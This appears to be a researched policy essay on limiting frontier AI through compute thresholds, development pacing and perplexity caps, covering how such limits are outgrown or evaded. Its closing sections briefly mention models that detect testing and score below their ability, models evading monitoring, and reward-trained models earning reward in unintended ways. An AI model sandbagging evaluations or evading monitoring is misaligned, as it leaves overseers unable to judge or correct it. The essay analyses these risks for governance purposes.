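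Much of this case depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand has little reason to accept these costs. Someone who accepts the 10 percent figure still has to believe that the agreement would reduce the risk. The paper claims only that historical precedents show similar mechanisms are feasible, not that they would work here.

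### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept compute thresholds as a way to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and argue that training computation is the best measure available for this. They argue that the safety measures a developer must take should depend instead on evaluations of the model itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

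The article notes that large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out small companies and universities. But the amount of computation is only loosely linked to danger. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as computation grows, while practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, but the article argues that getting the right answer is often what matters. It also cites estimates that improvements in methods have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months.

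These weaknesses matter less for a filter than for a ceiling. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, a regulator with powers like the European Commission's can still designate it for extra scrutiny. A ceiling set too low bans harmless work, and one set too high may allow the disaster it was meant to prevent. But a filter only helps if the scrutiny that follows can find the danger and someone has the power to act on it.

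### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei takes a position between these two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. But he thinks companies must slow down. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make them safer.

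His first essay proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as an employee, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states, limited to what they could verify. He wants safety talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

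The second essay proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve AI. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

This rule counts days, which are easier to count than FLOP. Deciding when a company is using a model to improve future models is harder, because its engineers might use the same model to write ordinary software. Only someone inside the company could check, so the plan depends heavily on the evaluators.

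Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, also compares AI development to driving through fog near a precipice, and argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the driver has to stop the car. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away. Waits of 14 days per generation would then add up to 12 weeks, while the proposed legal waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Häggström's criticism of the 14-day version is therefore fair, even by Amodei's standard.

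### Whether arms control is a good model

A limit on training computation would require countries to verify each other's compliance, and critics doubt that nuclear treaties show how to do this. Anthropic raised this doubt in a June 2026 report that otherwise favoured a slowdown if one were possible. It argued that verification regimes such as the one for the INF Treaty took decades to build, and "we don't have that long" (quoted in Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). It also argued that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead.

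The history partly supports the point about time. The INF Treaty, which brought inspectors into missile bases, was signed in 1987, eighteen years after the SALT talks began, and the two countries did not count the warheads on individual missiles until New START. But the first limits on launchers took less than three years to negotiate, because satellites could already photograph silos. An AI agreement could likewise start with the largest data centers.

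Smaller training runs are easier to hide. Satellites would probably find the site of a month-long 10^26 run but miss that of a 10^24 run, so the critics' case is weakest against a high ceiling and strongest against the one that Scher and colleagues propose. A ceiling low enough to seem safe is therefore also hard to enforce. Their draft tries to solve this by registering every cluster above 16 H100s, but they say that finding clusters may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

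The most serious difference is the incentive to cheat. Hiding a few extra warheads under New START would have gained a country almost nothing, so a moderate chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating. If one hidden training run could produce a decisive advantage, a country might accept a high risk of being caught. A compute ceiling would therefore have to work like the INF Treaty's ban, under which a single missile was a violation. The draft accepts this standard and points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its success, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

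The nuclear treaties provide no ready-made system for checking computation, as the critics say, but their argument does not show that countries should leave computation unlimited. The later governments start building verification, the longer it will take, and a high ceiling on runs that need enormous sites could be checked much sooner than a low one. A high ceiling would protect less, though, since dangerous models might need less computation than it allowed.

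Goldstein adds that a global pause is impossible without China, which Anthropic's report never mentions. He thinks China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead.

### The US government's position

The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. After a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. He also opposed working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

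On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Amodei, it also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

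Congress had not passed its own law, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described it in September as divided and inactive on AI regulation. State laws such as California's therefore set the main American thresholds, and a federal law could override them. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

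The administration's dealings with China have gone further than Trump's remarks suggest. The September summit led to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a US-China dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not limit the computation used to train AI models.

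## How compute limits can be outgrown or gamed

Even if the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, developers would keep getting better models out of smaller runs. Some would also look for ways to do more computation than was counted. SALT I had similar problems. The superpowers used MIRVs to put more warheads on a fixed number of launchers, and the Soviet Union exploited a vague rule on silos to deploy the SS-19.

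### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure progress in AI software by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Suppose the amount falls by a factor *g* each year. A run at the threshold *T* will then match a run that took *C* at the start after

years = log(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ log(*g*)

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pretraining computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6 when training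 data and model size stay the same. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match a level of ability that someone has already reached.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate | Time until a 10^24 FLOP run matches one that takes 10^26 today |
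|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, same data and model size | 9.8 years |
| 2.7 times | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.7 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, catching up with existing models | 1.1 years |

The catch-up rate matters most for a ceiling set below the largest existing models, because developers under the ceiling would at first repeat what others had already done. It is less useful for predicting how soon a small training run could go beyond any existing model, which a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent.

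None of these figures is reliable. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and the estimates mostly leave out post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another direct estimate, found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

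A compute ceiling might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both work better in larger training runs. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which language models use today. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most progress comes from using such methods in ever larger runs, it would slow once runs stopped growing, and the threshold would last longer than the table suggests.

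There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for 10^23 extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities stagnate once computation stops growing. But it adds that a lasting limit might lead researchers to develop methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

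Inspectors could test the models that developers declare to see whether a compute threshold was allowing more capable models over time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on a general-knowledge test than GPT-3, which the company trained with the same amount of computation about five years earlier. The usual remedy is to let officials lower the threshold. Another is to limit a model's performance, such as its measured loss, instead of its training computation.

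### Post-training and longer reasoning

A count of pretraining compute alone misses a large part of what makes models capable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer did. Too little data on post-training is public for anyone outside the companies to estimate a yearly rate of improvement from it.

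The EU's AI Act counts the computation used in post-training but not in inference, when the model answers questions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found the same omission in the revoked American order and in British policy. In Ansari's example, an ability needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best.

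That example is only an illustration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that training a model with 10 to 100 times more computation can cut the computation needed for each use by about a factor of ten. By that estimate, a developer who trained with 100 times less computation could compensate by using 10 to 100 times more on each answer. A company with a billion users could hardly afford that, but a government that wanted a few very good answers might be able to.

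Heavy use of this kind would show up in the chip-hours of large sites. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that if dangerous abilities took a lot of computation to bring out, only clusters already under monitoring might have enough. Ordinary use is much harder to monitor, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

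Ansari reviews twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use. Fifteen use technology that commercial providers already operate, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. This is a serious weakness in a treaty, because the party under inspection is a state. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

### Learning from a larger model

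In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the answers of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the computation. If the same ratio held for today's much larger models, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could come close to a model that took 3 × 10^25.

A student model is usually somewhat less capable than its teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones. That spread would still weaken the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because models that predate the agreement would be available as teachers.

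A student model may retain evidence of distillation. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test on small models, in which researchers measured how strongly a suspect model favoured 500 worked answers and compared it with models whose training they knew. They could tell almost nothing from single answers, but when they combined the signal from all 500, they separated distilled models from independent ones perfectly. The signal weakened when the student had learned from reworded answers, and an inspector would need access to both the teacher and the student.

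Drafters could count the teacher model's computation toward the student's total. The AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which is usually far less than the computation used to train the teacher. Counting the teacher's training as well would put every student of a 10^26 FLOP model over a 10^25 FLOP threshold, including small models that only sort email. It would be more practical for inspectors under the draft agreement to search the training data developers submit for text written by a larger model, though nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

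### What counts as one training run

A developer can stay under a limit on each run, such as the draft's limit on further training, by doing several runs.

A sounder definition would add an existing model's total compute to that of any run that starts from it, regardless of how much time had passed or who did the earlier work. The AI Act's cumulative count and California's inclusion of later modifications both go in this direction. SALT II similarly measured every silo enlargement from the original dimensions. The definition is harder to apply to models with more than one ancestor. Ansari cites earlier work that lists reusing components from existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one among the ways developers can end up with a stronger model than expected from its compute count. A treaty would have to state how much of each ancestor's computation counts toward the new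 model's total.

Developers can also spread a run across sites, because newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google. Companies have ordinary reasons to want this, such as keeping a run going when some hardware fails. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found in simulations that spread-out training could pass the proposed thresholds, though at extra cost, and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

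Barnett also suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that failed, governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, but they would then have to inspect many more places. Internet providers could look for unusual traffic between sites, although a competent adversary might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that monitors should track chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many data centers work together on the same training run.

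Treaty negotiators could borrow a definition from American export law. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds together the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A treaty could similarly count all computation whose results go into the same model as one training run, wherever and whenever it took place. Inspectors who found one small site would still have to show that it belonged to a larger run.

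### Chips built to fit the rule

The best real-world evidence of how developers respond to a limit comes from American controls on selling AI chips to China. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip if it both could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000.

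The rule covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by staying under one. A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800 in China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 was an A100 with its connection to other chips slowed to below 600 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100, the A100's successor, with its connection slowed in a similar way. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, judged that the modified chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work and reported that hundreds of thousands had gone to China. By August 2023, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s, according to DatacenterDynamics.

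The Commerce Department rewrote the test on 17 October 2023. It dropped the measure that Nvidia had designed around and added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, officials were probably worried that Chinese companies would buy larger numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the old threshold to 1,600 would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued models, whereas density separates new designs from old ones. The table shows how the rule treated data center chips bound for China.

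| Total processing performance | Full licence, mostly refused | Expedited licence | No licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density | | |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | Below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | | | Any density |

Chips meant for gaming faced lighter controls, and only if their total processing performance was 4,800 or more. Makers could not avoid the rule by mounting several weak chips on one circuit board, because it counted the board as a whole. The rule now restricted the A800 and H800.

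Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) read the revision as a warning to chip designers against making special versions for China, since "the rules will catch up". Nvidia made them anyway. SemiAnalysis soon published details of three, the H20, L20 and L2, and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The rule limited arithmetic and did not measure memory speed, so Nvidia could still offer its Chinese customers faster memory in the H20, which the Hudson Institute notes made the chip useful for running AI models on a large scale.

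Since then, the US government has moved the limit more than Nvidia's engineers have. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the bureau that runs the controls had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

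The November 2026 rule addresses a different way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data center, or a group of linked ones, that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 750 H100s). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. The rule came more than four years after the controls began, and customers can avoid the data-center requirement by staying under the threshold.

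Smuggling avoids the limit altogether. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had smuggled chips to China, but the company and the Justice Department were still investigating. These statements, together with the alleged fake servers in the Super Micro case, leave little doubt that smuggling happens. They do not establish how many chips are involved, and Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave none of the records investigators would use to find them.

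A treaty can avoid some of these problems by counting a chip if it crosses any one of several thresholds, not only if it crosses all of them. Avoiding sharp thresholds also helps. The Asia Society describes a proposal to replace the fixed thresholds in the export rules with a sliding scale of performance. Rating every chip in H100-equivalents would have a similar effect in a treaty. A chip that was 5 percent slower would count for 5 percent less, so designers would gain nothing by stopping just short of a threshold. The rules also have to be updated quickly. The Commerce Department took one year to respond to the A800, compared with the seven years between the vague rule on heavy missiles and the definition in SALT II, but Chinese companies still had time to place very large orders.

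### Whether a leaky limit is worth having

Supporters of compute limits accept most of these weaknesses but argue that even an imperfect limit raises costs and slows developers down. Hiding a run, buying smuggled chips and training across scattered sites are more expensive and slower than building one large data center. At Ho's rate of ten times a year, a ceiling 100 times below the largest existing runs would hold small developers back for about two years, roughly the extra time Amodei wanted for safety work.

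The reply is stronger for a trigger than for a ban. A ban mostly delays those who obey it, so a leak could put whoever cheats in the lead. The size of the leak therefore matters more than its existence. A country that smuggled a few thousand chips would be far behind one openly using a million, but it could be ahead of one that had stopped.

Lowering the threshold can make up for better algorithms only for a while. The largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unregistered, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the computation needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, governments would have to lower the ceiling to 10^22 FLOP after two years to block the same models, and 16 H100s could reach that in about a week. To make it take two years again, governments would have to cut the largest unregistered cluster from 16 chips to a sixth of one chip. Even if the computation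 needed fell only threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to drop to fewer than two chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by looking at which part of enforcement fails first. Under a very low threshold, inspectors could still monitor known sites, because they watch each chip individually. Tracking new chips would still work too, but finding small hidden sites would not. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that finding hidden sites matters most when an agreement begins, because the hidden stock of chips cannot grow if every new chip goes to a monitored site.

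This is why some drafts also restrict research. Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, thinks governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention.

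The objections are serious, and Barnett raises several of them. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of classified research too, and even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it has none. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing people will miss much of it. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

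Deciding what research to restrict is also hard. The draft's list of approved methods would keep new algorithms out of monitored runs, but Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data. Companies spend billions of dollars collecting, filtering and writing data, and most of that work looks like ordinary business. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says its agreement would limit improvements in data only "to some extent".

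All of these answers depend on when governments sign an agreement. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could still undo some failures to monitor hardware. Nobody can withdraw a training method once researchers have published it, so an agreement signed in 2028 would have to set its thresholds for the methods available that year.

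## Limiting measured capability instead: perplexity and evaluations

A treaty could also limit a model's quality instead of the chips and computation used to build it. New START made a similar change when it stopped attributing warheads to missile types and counted the reentry vehicles aboard each missile. Better training methods let developers build better models under a FLOP ceiling, but they would not help developers get past a limit on quality. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a similar argument from a personal comment by an employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The employee thought perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

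### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts each next token of text that its developer kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model reading from left to right gives "really" a probability of 10 percent, "like" 50 percent and "chocolate" 20 percent.

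1. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability: 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61.
2. Average them: 1.54. This is the loss, also called log-perplexity.
3. Raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power: 4.6. This is the perplexity.

A perplexity of 4.6 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the three words probabilities of 20, 50 and 40 percent would have a loss of 1.07 and a perplexity of 2.9.

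The loss also shows how far the model could compress the text, since a computer needs fewer bits to store what it can predict. Dividing the loss by 0.693 gives the number of bits per token.

### OpenAI's proposal

Amodei called in September for companies to slow down together but left open how to measure their pace, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pretraining as building a compressor and argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence this produces. He also published OpenAI's own losses, although he knew competitors would learn from them.

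The figures cover 13 base models (models fresh from pretraining), starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored them on a fixed sample of its internal source code that was held out of training. The abilities in the table come from 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the post, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

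| Loss | Probability of the correct token | What models at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason effectively in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Advanced mathematics and cybersecurity work |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects models in the last row to have transformative abilities that nobody may be testing for yet. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

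The post sets no value for the first limit, and OpenAI employees soon said that it was not a specific proposal. The post also doesn't define the milestone for lifting the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman objected on the forum LessWrong that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without an agreed test, the companies under the limit would decide for themselves when they had met the milestone.

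How soon a limit would start to constrain developers depends on how fast their models' loss falls. In their METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

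The acceleration may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and OpenAI concedes that it has little text held out of training for testing. Some capability indexes that combine many tests show no similar break in trend. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) presents this as only a hypothesis. A limit based on loss could therefore stop a company much earlier than one based on test scores.

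Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Any text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and small reductions near that floor may bring large gains in ability. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 38 percent of the remaining distance. If it were 0.30, the same step would close 13 percent. Negotiators would have to set a limit without knowing the floor.

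### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and says he wants to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can also measure loss on copies of a model saved during training, and can therefore stop a run before it crosses a limit.

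Kaplan, however, thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores on the index rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

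Kaplan also objects that companies could evade a limit with almost no sacrifice by training in ways that worsen the loss but leave the model just as capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable.

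A subtler version would also work. Suppose one symbol makes up 1 percent of the test text, and a model with a loss of 0.70 normally gives it a probability of 40 percent where it occurs. If the developer trained the model to give it 0.01 percent instead, the loss would rise to about 0.78.

An inspector who saw the probability of every token would notice that trick, but probably not a better disguised one. START I addressed a similar problem, missiles tested with fewer warheads than they could carry, by setting a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight. A perplexity limit could similarly presume that a model is at least as good as its training computation would normally make it. Cheating is also less attractive because a company would have to deliberately spoil a score that its own researchers use. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training,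 but*, accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained by reward can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks it trains models on) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

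He would keep loss as one measure, alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests using these measures together with the waiting period that Amodei wants after each new model. He and Pachocki, who had also asked for "other measurements", disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about whether to use several measures.

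### How much a perplexity cap would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much room a cap would leave. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's public measure, from that loss and the release date:

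score = constant + *a* × loss + *b* × release date

The value of *b* is the yearly rise in scores among models with equally good pretraining, estimated at 6.9 points (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the frontier (interval 35 to 75 percent).

If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so that two years under it would bring roughly the same improvement as one year without it. That would add roughly one year, the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

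Ivanov's equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the result barely changed when he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing share of code in its training data.

But he is unsure that the estimate carries over to closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Nobody in his sample was under a cap, and a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more resources into post-training and longer reasoning, so capability might rise faster than the 52 percent suggests. It might also rise more slowly, because developers may have distilled some open-weight models from stronger closed ones, and that source of improvement would shrink if a cap held the closed models back.

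OpenAI's record shows how much the answer depends on the period. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, its base models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A cap at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow the company. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a cap would have more effect now.

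### Checking a company's score

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the heights. A model with a loss of 0.76 at one company may be better or worse than a model with the same loss at the other.

Part of the difference comes from how each company divides text into tokens. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58, so the second model would seem much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment to compare his 19 models.

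A shared test set would solve most of the remaining problems. It would need text that no company had trained on, which is why Ivanov used only material written after his models' training data ended. It would also need several kinds of text, since his scores on individual datasets did not always agree closely. The organisers would have to keep the text secret until each test and replace it regularly, because a company that had seen it could train on it or make its model do worse on it. Each replacement would shift the scale, but the organisers could measure the shift by scoring an older model on both the old and the new text.

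Getting access to the model is the harder problem. Companies that keep their weights private usually let customers use only the post-trained version, so outsiders can't measure the base model's loss. Inspectors could bring the test text to the company, run the model on it using the company's computers, and take away only a score, much as a warhead detector with an information barrier shows only a pass or a fail. But they would still need proof that the model they tested was the company's newest one. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders names an outside verifier.

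### Testing what the finished model can do

Capability evaluations track the danger more closely, because they test what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an exercise in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Evaluators then compare the two groups' success rates. Some developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards and link test results to decisions about development and release.

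Developers can evaluate a model only after training it, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed limiting FLOP instead. Loss gives an earlier warning than evaluations do.

Test scores can also understate a model's ability. Evaluators with limited time or access may fail to draw out an ability that users find later, and a model may score below its ability when it detects that it is being tested. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit would have reason to encourage both. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although a high score shows that it has the ability tested. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

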